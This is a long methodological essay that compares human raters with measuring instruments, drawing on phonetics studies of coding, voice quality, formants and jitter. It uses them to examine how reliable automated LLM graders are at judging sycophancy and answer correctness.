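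Both numbers are correct, but they support different claims. The first means the study's count of true texts is unreliable. The second means the two people could spot a problematic text, though the test may have been easy. The audit of 150 texts found only eight misleading ones, and all eight resulted from a fabricated statistic that the researchers' prompt had introduced.

### An aligner among the coders

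Kendall and colleagues also used a forced aligner to choose between "-in" and "-ing" for each of the 1,135 words that three people had coded. Its choices differed from the people's on 12.1% of the words, which the researchers describe as on par with the 13.7% on which the people disagreed among themselves.

The 13.7% includes every word on which at least one of the three coders differed from the others, while the 12.1% includes only words on which the aligner contradicted all three. The 12.1% leaves out every word that split the coders, even though the aligner must have contradicted at least one of them on each of those words.

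A fairer comparison takes one pair at a time. Three coders make three pairs, which gives 3,405 comparisons over the 1,135 words. Pairing the aligner with each coder in turn gives 3,405 more. The published counts are enough to work out both:

| Coders' choices | Words | Aligner "-in" | Aligner "-ing" | Coder–coder disagreements | Aligner–coder disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three "-in" | 701 | 633 | 68 | 0 | 204 |
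| Two "-in", one "-ing" | 111 | 94 | 17 | 222 | 128 |
| One "-in", two "-ing" | 44 | 27 | 17 | 88 | 71 |
| All three "-ing" | 279 | 69 | 210 | 0 | 207 |
| Total | 1,135 | 823 | 312 | 310 | 610 |

Two coders disagreed with each other about 9% of the time. The aligner disagreed with a coder about 18% of the time, or twice as often, so it is not on par with another person on this measure.

That doesn't prove the aligner is wrong twice as often. The coders were colleagues with similar training, and none of them speaks African American Language, the variety they were coding, so they may have misheard some words in the same way. But the claim that the aligner performs about as well as a person is based on how often it agrees with people, and the per-pair figures don't support that claim.

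### The right total from the wrong items

The aligner did much better on the overall rate. It labelled 72.5% of the words "-in", while the majority of coders chose "-in" for 71.5%. An evaluator who compared only these totals would think the two methods were nearly interchangeable.

The totals nearly match because the aligner's mismatches with the majority almost cancel out. It labelled 85 words "-ing" that the majority heard as "-in", and 96 words "-in" that the majority heard as "-ing". There are 181 mismatches (16% of the words), but the totals differ by only 11 words.

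The cancellation depends on this particular mix of words. The aligner mislabelled about 10% of the "-in" words and 30% of the "-ing" words, measured against the majority. If those error rates held for everyone, a speaker who said "-in" 50% of the time would appear to say it 60% of the time, and one who said it 90% of the time would appear to say it 84% of the time. A true difference of 40 points between the speakers would shrink to 24. The study's results fit this pattern, since the effects of gender, age and social class on pronunciation were all smaller when estimated from the aligner's labels than from the coders'.

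Another part of the study shows how little a matching total can prove. Kendall and colleagues trained classifiers to tell "-in" from "-ing" using acoustic measurements. They trained one on words that people had coded and another on words whose pronunciation doesn't vary in this way, such as "begin" and "thing". They then tested both on 516 words about which two coders had agreed, 60.3% of them "-in":

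| Training data | Words labelled correctly | Estimated rate of "-in" |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded words | 79.3% | 69.0% |
| Words such as "begin" and "thing" | 75.2% | 60.3% |

The second classifier got the rate exactly right while mislabelling a quarter of the words. The first made fewer mistakes but overestimated the rate by almost nine points, because most of its mistakes were in the same direction. The first is better for finding individual examples of "-in", and the second is better if only the overall rate in this sample matters. Neither would be safe to use on a new sample with a different mix of speakers.

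### An effect that only the people found

The researchers also found that, in the coders' labels for the 1,135 words, longer words were less likely to end in "-in", and the effect was statistically significant ($p = 0.019$). In the aligner's labels for the same words, word length had almost no effect ($p = 0.91$).

Perhaps speakers really do use "-in" less in longer words, as earlier research had found, and the aligner missed it. Or the coders may have heard what they expected. They listened to each word in context and knew which word it was, and Kendall, who worked on this study, had also done the earlier research on word length. Expectation bias of this kind is plausible, because another study that the researchers cite found that untrained listeners reported hearing "-in" more often in grammatical contexts where it is more common.

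The acoustic classifiers help to decide between these explanations. Both showed a significant effect of word length in the set of 516 words. The classifier trained on hand-coded words could have learned the coders' bias, but the other was trained on words such as "begin" and "thing", without human judgments of the pronunciations in question, so it could not have learned the bias that way. Its result suggests that at least part of the effect is in the speech itself.

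There are still reasons for caution. Two people had agreed on all 516 words, so human judgment had already shaped the sample. Vowels may also change in longer words for unrelated reasons, and a classifier could mistake that change for "-ing". The effect was about twice as large in the coders' labels as in either classifier's. The coders' expectations could have inflated their figure, but random errors could equally have reduced the classifiers' figures.

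The contrast between $p = 0.019$ and $p = 0.91$ also doesn't by itself show that the coders' and aligner's estimates of the effect differ. The coders' estimate was −0.68 with a standard error of 0.29, and the aligner's was −0.03 with a standard error of 0.25. The margins of error overlap, and the study doesn't test the difference between the two estimates. An effect can be significant in one set of labels and not in another even when the difference between the estimates isn't significant.

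### Standards that drift

The coders had two categories that English speakers know well. But clinicians who assess voice disorders rate how rough or breathy a patient's voice sounds, often from 1 to 5, and ordinary English doesn't define the boundary between a 3 and a 4.

Gerratt, Kreiman and colleagues (1993), in *Comparing Internal and External Standards in Voice Quality Judgments*, proposed that a listener rates a voice by comparing it with a standard held in memory. These standards come from each person's experience, so they differ between people. They can also shift within one person, for example after hearing a run of unusually healthy voices.

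To test this, the researchers asked 12 clinicians to rate the roughness of 22 synthetic recordings of the vowel "ah". In one session, the clinicians used an ordinary 5-point scale and their own idea of roughness. In another, each point on the scale had a recorded example, called an anchor, and they chose the anchor that best matched the voice. They rated every voice twice in each session without being told about the repeats.

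| | Own standards | Recorded anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians gave the same rating | 50.2% | 68.4% |
| One clinician gave the same rating twice | 54.2% | 75.0% |
| Average correlation between two clinicians | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The first two rows show that, without anchors, the clinicians disagreed with themselves almost as often as with one another. Much of what looks like a difference of opinion between two raters may therefore be inconsistency in each of them. Having raters judge some items twice would reveal this, but few of the AI studies described so far report doing so.

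The ratings also moved in the direction the researchers had predicted. They had deliberately included many normal and mildly rough voices, expecting the moderately rough ones to stand out more as the session went on. The clinicians did rate the moderately rough voices as significantly rougher the second time, but only when they had no anchors. A sycophancy panel that reads hundreds of neutral replies could drift in a similar way and flag a mildly flattering reply more readily at the end of the day than at the start.

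Even with anchors, clinicians were still somewhat inconsistent, especially about voices that fell exactly between two anchors. The experiment was also easier than real practice, because the synthetic voices differed in only one respect and five of them were identical to the anchors. Anchors improve reliability, but not necessarily validity. If an evaluator chose poor example replies to illustrate each level of sycophancy, raters would agree more closely on inaccurate ratings.

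The table also shows that ratings can correlate strongly without often matching. Without anchors, the clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.85 but were identical only half the time. The correlation was high because the clinicians agreed about which voices were rougher and were rarely more than one point apart. Such ratings may be good enough for ranking patients, but not for a rule such as "treat anyone rated 4 or above".

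*Validity of rating scale measures of voice quality* examined listener agreement separately for each voice in five earlier data sets. For breathiness and roughness, listeners agreed very poorly on voices whose average rating fell in the middle of the scale. If half the listeners rate a voice 1 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, though nobody thought the voice was moderately rough. According to the study, these mid-scale averages indicated only that listeners disagreed. A reply with an average sycophancy score of 3 out of 5 could have the same problem, so evaluators should look at the spread of its ratings before treating it as moderately sycophantic.

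### More than one reasonable rating

Better anchors or more training can help when a rater's standard drifts, but they help less when the question allows two answers. For example, if a user shares a first poem and the model replies, "What a lovely start!", one rater might call the reply sycophantic because the poem is bad, and another might call it ordinary encouragement. A third might think both descriptions are fair and pick one only because the form requires it.

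Guerdan and colleagues distinguish rating indeterminacy from ordinary disagreement. Rating indeterminacy occurs when a single rater considers several ratings correct, because the item lacks context or the definition is vague. If two raters both think either of two labels is reasonable and each picks one at random, they will disagree half the time even though they hold the same opinion.

Forcing raters to choose also loses information that an evaluator can't recover later. Suppose that 100 people judge each of two replies:

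| | Only "sycophantic" is reasonable | Only "not sycophantic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Forced votes for "sycophantic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Second reply | 0 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

The two replies get identical votes because the 80 people who accept both labels for the second reply split evenly when they have to choose one. Yet 80 people would accept the label "sycophantic" for the second reply, compared with only 40 for the first. Guerdan and colleagues proved that whenever a task forces a choice without a rule for what to do when more than one label seems acceptable, infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit the same votes.

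Making raters choose a single answer can distort tests of automated graders, because models and people may resolve the same uncertainty differently. In the study, eight models rated items twice, once choosing a single answer and once marking every answer they accepted. When models chose the negative answer in a task about whether summaries were fluent, they would also have accepted the positive one between about 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. A grader compared with forced human votes can therefore look wrong when it differs from people only in how it breaks ties, or look right by accident.

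When the researchers compared forced choices in their toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first among the eight graders and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first when they took account of every rating people might accept. In the fluency task, choosing a grader by one standard measure of agreement added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

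These results depend on assumptions about which other answers people would have accepted, because the existing data sets recorded only their forced choices. The researchers simulated those other answers using a range of values based on what the models had done, and the standard measures got worse as the assumed indeterminacy increased. The experiments show that forced choices can badly mislead an evaluator, but not how often this happens with real raters.

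The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined option such as "both are reasonable". If that isn't possible, raters can mark every answer they accept. This takes more effort, but the researchers found that collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They compared the average human rating with scores from automated graders and from reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train other models. The scores matched the human ratings substantially less well on answers that raters disagreed about and on answers of similar quality.

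Some of that drop would occur even with perfectly good graders. When answers are all of similar quality, there is less variation for a score to track, so the correlation tends to fall. Answers that divide raters often have average ratings near the middle of the scale, which narrows the range further, and those averages are less precise. The researchers got the same result when they selected the answers in other ways, but any set of similar answers has this limitation. Their result still shows that a strong overall correlation can come mostly from the easy cases. Such a score agrees with people least when a developer uses it to choose between two good answers.

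### Agreement about models and about replies

Evaluators often want to know which of several models behaves best, and don't need every individual verdict to be right. *PersistBench* tested its graders in this way. Six people judged responses from eight models, and the researchers combined their judgments using a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that turns the results of head-to-head comparisons into a score for each competitor. The human and automated rankings correlated strongly, at −0.884 for sycophancy. (The sign is negative presumably because a high score from people is good and a high failure rate is bad.)

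The same benchmark's sycophancy grader agreed less well with human labels on single responses, where the counts for its 50 human-labelled samples imply a kappa of 0.54. Both results can be true because errors on single responses partly average out over hundreds of them. But with only eight models, a correlation of that size is compatible, by a standard approximation, with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98.

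Averaging also works only if the grader makes similar errors on every model. Suppose the invented panel is right, and the grader's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 94% hold for two models whose true rates of sycophancy are 9% and 20%. The grader will flag about 13% and 21% of their replies, which is too high for both models but ranks them correctly. Now suppose the first model's replies are unusually polite, and the grader wrongly flags 15% of its acceptable replies instead of 6%. The grader will then flag about 21% of replies from each model. The correlation across eight models could still be high despite one such mistake, so evaluators should check the grader's errors on each model separately.

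Human raters and an instrument can also agree on which group of items scores higher on average but agree only weakly on single items. Kanaan and colleagues used an automated grader to select texts that seemed credible and worth sharing. Human raters found the accepted texts more trustworthy than the rejected ones, but by only 0.287 points on a five-point scale. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.038$) but probably too small for the grader's decision to predict how trustworthy people will find any particular text. The researchers concluded that acceptance by the grader did not directly measure deceptiveness, and they built a separate set of 196 false notices to test whether models would act on misinformation.

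## How instruments go wrong

When an instrument and a panel disagree, either could be wrong. To find out which, an evaluator needs to know how the instrument produces a reading, including the settings someone chose and the conditions under which its calculations work. Phoneticians know a lot about this for acoustic instruments because they can sometimes establish what the reading should have been.

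### Formants in high voices

When someone speaks, the vocal folds produce sound at the fundamental frequency and at whole-number multiples of it, called harmonics. A voice at 100 hertz has harmonics at 200, 300 and 400 hertz, and so on. The throat and mouth have resonances, which amplify harmonics close to them in frequency. The resonances depend on how the speaker positions the tongue and lips, so phoneticians want to locate them, but a recorded vowel has energy mainly at the harmonics.

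The usual software method, linear predictive coding, predicts each sample of the recording from the $p$ samples before it:

$$s_n \approx a_1 s_{n-1} + a_2 s_{n-2} + \dots + a_p s_{n-p}$$

*A practical guide to calculating vocal tract length and scale-invariant formant patterns* explains that this works because the signal partly repeats itself as sound waves bounce back and forth in the vocal tract. The software finds the weights $a_1$ to $a_p$ that best predict a short stretch of speech, often about 30 milliseconds. It uses the weights to calculate a smooth curve of how strongly the vocal tract would amplify each frequency, and reports the peaks as formants. The user has to choose $p$, the number of weights. Each peak needs two weights, so a low $p$ can merge two formants into one, and a high $p$ can add peaks that match nothing in the vocal tract.

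The harmonics of a high voice are far apart, so few of them fall near any one resonance. Suppose a vowel has a resonance at 450 hertz. At a pitch of 100 hertz, the nearest harmonics are at 400 and 500. At a pitch of 200, they are at 400 and 600, and the peak of the curve tends to be too close to 400. If the pitch is higher than the resonance, the usual algorithm can't detect the resonance, a limit that *Individual differences in vocal size exaggeration* calls a measurement floor. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the vowel in "tea" has its lowest resonance at 268 hertz, which the algorithm would miss if a child said the word at a pitch of 300.

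Shadle, Nam and Whalen (2016), in *Comparing measurement errors for formants in synthetic and natural vowels*, tested several methods on 45 synthetic vowels. They set the lowest resonance to one of five values between 350 and 450 hertz and the pitch to one of nine values between 133 and 200 hertz, so they knew the correct reading for every vowel. Four phoneticians measured the vowels by hand from a display of the harmonics. Three of them had at least 20 years' experience, yet all four placed the resonance too close to the nearest harmonic, by up to 118 hertz. The standard software made smaller errors of the same kind.

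Two other methods did much better. A newer algorithm designed for high voices was never wrong by more than 15 hertz in its best configuration. The researchers themselves, reading values from a sharper kind of spectrogram, were within 4 hertz on every vowel but one. (They had also made the vowels, so they knew the range of true values.)

On real speech, the newer algorithm was much less convincing. In one woman's recording of "heed", its estimate rose from about 150 to 400 hertz within the first half of the vowel. Nobody knows the true values for natural speech, so the researchers used the sharper spectrogram as the reference. Compared with that reference, the standard software's readings averaged 96 and 77 hertz too high for the two women, and 57 and 32 hertz too high for the two men. These figures come from one word per speaker, but they are consistent with the results for synthetic vowels.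 A researcher comparing women's vowels with men's could mistake part of this error for a difference in how they speak.

Human hearing doesn't have this bias, a finding that Whalen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Formants are easy to measure; resonances, not so much*, credit to a 1986 study by Klatt. Phoneticians can therefore hear a vowel correctly and still mismeasure it when they read it off a display, because the display shows the same harmonics that bias the software's measurements.

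Whalen and colleagues also point out that "formant" can mean either a peak in the recorded sound, which is easy to measure, or a resonance of the vocal tract, which is usually what researchers care about. A reading of the peak can be badly wrong as a measure of the resonance. This is a validity problem, so more data doesn't necessarily help. Chen, Whalen and Shadle (2019) synthesised vowels modelled on those in four earlier studies to test whether large samples remove the bias, and Whalen and colleagues conclude that systematic errors can persist even in large collections of speech. They advise researchers to report and justify their settings, and to check whether the measured formants rise and fall with pitch.

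### Jitter in rough voices

Jitter is the variation in length from one cycle of vocal fold vibration to the next. It correlates moderately to highly with how rough a voice sounds, so clinicians often use it as an objective index of voice disorders. A common formula divides the average difference between neighbouring cycles by the average cycle length:

$$\text{jitter} = \frac{\text{average of } |T_i - T_{i+1}|}{\text{average of } T_i}$$

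If four cycles last 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0 milliseconds, the average difference is 0.13 milliseconds and the jitter is 1.3%.

Rabinov, Kreiman and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing reliability of perceptual and acoustic measures of voice*, tested whether acoustic measurement was more reliable than listening. Ten experienced listeners rated the roughness of 50 voices, from normal to severely disordered, by marking a point on a 75-millimetre line. The researchers measured the jitter of the same voices with several analysis packages, one of which let a person mark the cycles by hand. Overall, the listeners agreed with one another at least as well as the packages did.

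The listeners became more reliable as the voices became more disordered, while the packages quickly became unreliable. The listeners also disagreed in predictable ways, whereas differences between the packages seemed random. So the packages were least reliable for the patients a clinic most needs to assess, and reliability is not a reason to prefer them. However, the study compared agreement about roughness with agreement about jitter, which are different properties, and it doesn't show that the listeners' ratings were more valid.

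The formula requires clear cycles, which a very rough voice may not have, and small mistakes in finding the cycles have large effects on the jitter reading. If a program analyses one second of speech at 100 hertz and misses one boundary, it treats two 10-millisecond cycles as one of 20. Its estimate of pitch falls by only 1%, from 100 hertz to 99. But the long cycle differs from each of its neighbours by 10 milliseconds, which adds about two percentage points to the jitter and would raise a reading of 1.3% to 3.3%.

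This may help explain why programs that agree about pitch can disagree about jitter. Bielamowicz, Kreiman and colleagues (1996), in *Comparison of voice analysis systems for perturbation measurement*, found that commercial programs agreed well on fundamental frequency but poorly on how voices ranked by jitter and similar measures. They concluded that such measures can't be reliably applied to even mildly irregular voices. *Comparison of fundamental frequency and perturbation measurements among three analysis systems* (1995) found the same contrast in recordings of 20 patients, even with standardised recording and analysis.

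### One question, 46 teams

Even when an instrument works, someone has to decide what to measure with it. In *Multidimensional Signals and Analytic Flexibility*, a 2023 study, 46 teams of speech researchers analysed the same recordings of 30 German speakers giving instructions to a partner. Every team was trying to find out whether speakers change their pronunciation when they combine words in an unusual way. The project's website, Many Speech Analyses, gives the example of asking someone to put a cube on a blue banana rather than a yellow one.

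The organisers could combine the results of 33 teams, which had submitted 119 analyses. No two analyses were the same. Thirteen teams reported at least one statistically reliable effect, and the other 20 reported none. The estimates ranged from −0.70 to 1.01 standard deviations, equivalent to differences in vowel length of −23 to 34 milliseconds. The combined estimate was close to zero.

Some of these results don't conflict, since speakers could change their pitch without changing the length of their vowels. About 37% of the analyses used pitch and 33% used duration, and most of the rest used loudness or formants. But five teams that measured pitch in the noun got estimates from −0.35 to 0.19. They used different summaries of pitch, such as the average or the highest value, and different statistical models. About 9% of the linear models didn't account for each speaker having contributed many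 recordings, which tends to make an effect look more certain than it is.

The researchers' prior belief in the effect, their experience and other teams' ratings of their analyses did not clearly predict their results. In a comparison the organisers had not planned, results varied more within teams than between them. Blinding the teams to the hypothesis would therefore probably have done little to bring the results closer together, though deciding beforehand which measurement would count as the answer might have done much more.

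The organisers estimated that the choice of analysis alone could change a result about vowel or consonant length by 7 to 14 milliseconds, and phoneticians have argued for decades over effects of that size.

### A coder that was less accurate for one gender

Software that learns from labelled examples leaves fewer of these choices to the analyst, but it can learn the wrong thing from the examples. In Southland, in the south of New Zealand, some speakers pronounce the *r* in words such as "car" and others don't. Researchers trained an automatic coder to detect this *r* from 180 acoustic measurements, using labels that one linguist had assigned by ear. A later analysis compared its accuracy for women and men:

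| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Words in which the linguist heard an *r* | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| Coder correct overall | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Coder correct when there was an *r* | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| Coder correct when there was no *r* | 96.3% | 91.1% |

The coder's overall figures are better for women, although only about a third of the examples came from them. But it missed almost half of the women's *r*s, and it was more likely to report an *r* that wasn't there when the speaker was a man. If women and men in a new sample both pronounced the *r* 30% of the time, a coder with these error rates would report 18% for women and 26% for men, a gender difference that doesn't exist. This is a serious fault for a linguist studying how men and women speak, and it can't be detected from the overall accuracy.

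Men in the training examples pronounced the *r* about twice as often as women, so the coder could gain accuracy by treating signs of a male voice as signs of an *r*. Pitch was one of those signs. The researcher who found the problem tried 23 remedies, such as removing pitch from the measurements or balancing the examples. Ten left no significant difference between women and men. Every remedy that made the coder fairer also made it less accurate on at least one measure.

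All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with the linguist's labels, which may themselves be biased. New Zealanders associate the Southland *r* with rugged, rural masculinity, and a listener who shares that association might hear the *r* more readily in a man's speech. If the labels contain that bias, a coder could reproduce it perfectly and appear completely fair.

### Automated graders, step by step

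An automated grader is harder to inspect than a formant tracker, but it also produces its readings in steps. An evaluator writes a prompt containing the material to be judged, defines the criterion in a rubric and picks a scale. The model then generates an answer, partly at random, and a program extracts a score from it. Researchers have measured failures at every step.

**The prompt.** A grader can judge only with what it knows and what the prompt supplies. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, collected 1,200 answers by language models to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance, and had three people label each answer as correct or incorrect. They then had models grade the answers in three ways: with no reference answer, with one the grader had written itself, and with one a person had written. The table gives the grader's agreement with the human labels,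 where 1 is perfect:

| Grader and questions | No reference answer | Grader's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, questions it got right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got right | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The graders were poor at marking questions they couldn't answer, and using their own answers as references helped little. With a human-written reference, they marked these questions almost as well as the ones they could answer. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more when it had good reference answers than GPT-4o did with model-written ones.

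However, the human labellers had the same reference answers. Some of the gain could come from giving both sides the same answer key, and a mistake in the key would then mislead both in the same way. Krumdick and colleagues had each of their new answers checked at least twice, but they found mistakes in reference answers that were already in use. Of 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots, 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

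The same weakness could affect sycophancy graders. A grader without information about whether a user's claim is true has to guess from the tone of the reply whether agreeing with the claim was sycophantic.

A model grader can be usable for one criterion and useless for another, even on the same text. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three models grade the same summaries three times under identical conditions. Qwen 3 and a smaller, distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 were fairly consistent when they rated how well a summary's sentences fitted together or whether its facts were right, but very inconsistent when they rated fluency. Agreement with human experts on fluency was low or even negative. Evidence that a grader handles factual errors well is therefore little help in predicting how it will handle flattery.

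Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one set of scores is consistently higher than the other. The students' average scores agreed best with the models' average scores on the 0 to 5 scale and worst on the 0 to 10 scale.

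Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so a coarser scale can't be the reason. 0 to 5 isn't always the best choice, because the best scale differed between tasks. More importantly, the models' scores didn't simply change in proportion to the scale. They stayed consistent across scales on tasks with fairly clear criteria, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but were much less consistent when the models rated the quality of summaries or conversations. An evaluator who counts replies above 3.5 out of 5 as sycophantic can't assume that a cut-off of 7 out of 10 would give the same count.

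Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely ones, so a model used as a grader can give a different verdict each time it grades the same item. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Their graders judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. Accuracy on this task is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%.

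| Grader | Agreement with itself (alpha) | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

On MT-Bench, where the grader picks the better of two conversations or calls a tie, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. These data sets don't record whether people would repeat their verdicts, so it isn't clear that human raters would be more consistent. The clinicians who rated rough voices without anchors repeated their own ratings just over half the time.

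One fix is to switch off random sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that this hurts performance, but compared with a single sampled run the losses are at most 0.7 points, no larger than the usual variation between runs. The larger loss is the 1.4 to 3 points that a majority vote would have gained. Switching off sampling also hides the problem, because Llama 3.1 would then give perfectly repeatable verdicts that were only a little better than chance.

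*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined the final verdicts of 14 models that graded comments other models had written to help school students fix 366 faulty Python programs. Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. As detectors of bad comments, they had high specificity and very low sensitivity.

Overall accuracy hides a grader's failure to catch most invalid comments, because people had labelled only about 7.5% of the comments invalid. A grader that accepted 96% of the valid comments and caught 25% of the invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time, which is less often than a grader that accepted every comment (92.5%).

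Such a grader would also make weak models look almost as good as strong ones. If 95% of one model's comments were valid and 80% of another's, the grader would accept about 95% and 92%, shrinking the real gap of 15 points to about three.

A stricter grader isn't necessarily better. Gemini 2.5-Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. With 7.5% of comments invalid, about four out of five of its rejections would be mistakes. The largest error by any single grader in the study was a 17.6-point underestimate of the share of a model's comments that were valid. Combining graders didn't help much either, since a majority vote of all 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

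The researchers' program couldn't extract a verdict from 9.7% of the graders' outputs because fields were missing or didn't match. Their repairs included treating "incorrect" as "invalid" and matching comments whose wording differed slightly. The repairs changed none of the graders' judgments, but they cut the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 points to 4.8.

Jain and colleagues studied one demanding task and left open whether the pattern holds elsewhere. The sycophancy grader in *PersistBench* caught most of the failures that people had labelled, so graders don't always miss most bad outputs.

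### Newer graders

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and some of the failures have probably shrunk. For example, Qwen 3 was far more consistent than Llama 3.1. The published tests on 2026 models measure agreement among graders more than their accuracy.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) had four models (Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same 300 conversations with identical instructions. Each grader decided whether the assistant had ended up taking a side, and the benchmark used these decisions to measure sycophancy. Pairs of graders disagreed on 10% to 22% of the conversations, mostly where the assistant was between neutral and leaning one way. The choice of grader therefore matters even with identical instructions, at least for borderline replies. Comparing the graders can't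 reveal a mistake that all four make.

Some graders still accept too many answers. The grader in Yeom and colleagues' 2026 study accepted far more answers to a multiple-choice exam than the human reviewers did.

Krumdick and colleagues' finding is likely to hold for stronger models too, but on harder questions. A stronger model can answer more of their finance questions, so it should also grade answers to more of them well. However, evaluators also want to grade answers to questions at the limit of what models can do, and the grader may again be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. A human-written reference answer would still help, though fewer people could write it.

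*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews the literature and concludes that, on subjective tasks, well-prompted graders agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. The review relies mostly on older studies, including one from 2023 in which GPT-4 matched the human consensus more often than individual people did. Haldar and Hockenmaier got the opposite result on MT-Bench, where people agreed with one another 82.7% of the time and their best grader agreed with people 71.9% of the time.

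Part of the dispute may come from how researchers calculate the human benchmark. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied graders in software engineering and found that pooling human ratings into one label can change the conclusions about a grader. They recommend grouping items by how much people agreed about them. Within each group, the evaluator sets one person's ratings aside and checks whether the grader matches the remaining people as well as that person does. This would show whether a grader does as well as a person on the easy items but much worse on the contested ones.

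### Synthetic vowels and planted errors

Phoneticians can use the theory of how the vocal tract shapes sound to predict when a formant tracker will fail and in which direction. When they see a high pitch and a low formant, they know to distrust the reading without checking it against another measurement. Evaluators have no comparable theory of automated graders. They know some of the graders' tendencies, such as scoring longer answers higher, but they can't use a prompt and reply to calculate how far off the score is likely to be.

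Phoneticians can also test an instrument by synthesising a vowel with a resonance at exactly 450 hertz and comparing the reading with that value. Without a known value, comparing instruments only shows that they differ. Shadle and colleagues describe a study of French dialects in which two widely used programs differed by 63 hertz on the lowest formant, and the researchers couldn't tell which program was right, if either was. Evaluators have the same problem when they check automated graders only against other automated graders.

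For factual questions, evaluators can make something close to a synthetic vowel by planting an error in a verified answer and checking whether the grader notices. Sycophancy is harder to test this way. An evaluator can write five versions of a reply, each more flattering than the last, and check whether the grader ranks them in order. The order is known but the correct value for each version isn't, because people still have to decide at which version the flattery becomes excessive.

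Testing against known values also has limits in phonetics. Synthetic vowels are unnaturally clean, and some synthesisers use the same mathematical model as the software they are meant to test, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. Shadle and colleagues' newer algorithm was the best automatic method on synthetic vowels but still gave implausible readings for real women's voices. Planted errors could similarly mislead evaluators if they are easier to spot than the mistakes models make on their own.

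## Differences that one measure finds and the other misses

An instrument and a human rater can disagree without either being wrong. A difference may be too small for one of them to detect, or a rater may hear it but have no way to record it. Phoneticians have documented both. They have also argued since the 1980s about some German word endings, where the measured difference is so small that the experiments may have produced it.

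### Two sounds, one symbol

A toddler learning English may seem to say "doe" for both "doe" and "toe". A transcriber writes *d* each time, and anyone reading the transcript will conclude that the child hasn't learned the distinction. In 1980, Macken and Barton checked this kind of conclusion by measuring voice onset time in the speech of four children as they grew from about 16 to 28 months old. In adult English, voice onset time averages less than 20 milliseconds for stops like *d* and at least 40 milliseconds for stops like *t*.

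The children began with short voice onset times for both kinds of stop. Later, their *t* became longer than their *d* on average, but both still fell within the adult range for *d*. Their *t* moved into its own adult range only after that. In the middle stage, a child might average 8 milliseconds for *d* and 17 for *t* (invented figures). The child is pronouncing the two consonants differently, but an adult will usually hear *d* in both. Phoneticians call this a covert contrast, a measurable difference between two sounds that transcribers write with the same symbol.

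Two children with the same transcript can differ in what they have learned. *Covert contrast in the acquisition of second language phonology* (Eckman, Iverson and Song, 2014) describes a 1986 study by Gierut and Dinnsen of two four-year-olds whose transcripts showed the same errors. Measurements showed that one of them was distinguishing the sounds, both in voice onset time and in how long the child blocked the air. This matters to therapists because Tyler and colleagues found that children with a covert contrast like this one progress faster in therapy.

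Macken and Barton did not test whether adults could hear the children's distinction. They inferred that it would be hard to hear, and added that they didn't think they could hear it themselves. Hitchcock and Koenig (2021), in *Adult perception of stop consonant voicing in American-English-learning toddlers*, tested the assumption directly. For their final experiment, they chose 288 recordings of six two-year-olds saying "doe", "toe", "boo" and "Pooh", with a balance of intended sounds at each voice onset time. Twenty graduate students in speech-language pathology heard each recording twice and chose between *d* and *t*, or between *b* and *p*:

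| Voice onset time | Intended *d*, heard as *t* | Intended *t*, heard as *t* | Intended *b*, heard as *p* | Intended *p*, heard as *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | 7% | 15% | 2% | 11% |
| 20–30 ms | 9% | 61% | 24% | 62% |
| 30–100 ms | 51% | 97% | 71% | 93% |

Macken and Barton were largely right about sounds with the shortest voice onset times. Below 20 milliseconds, listeners heard only 15% of the intended *t*s as *t*. They heard an even smaller share of the intended *d*s as *t*, so their answers still gave a slight indication of which sound the child had meant. Between 20 and 30 milliseconds the difference was large, with listeners hearing 61% of the intended *t*s as *t* and 9% of the intended *d*s.

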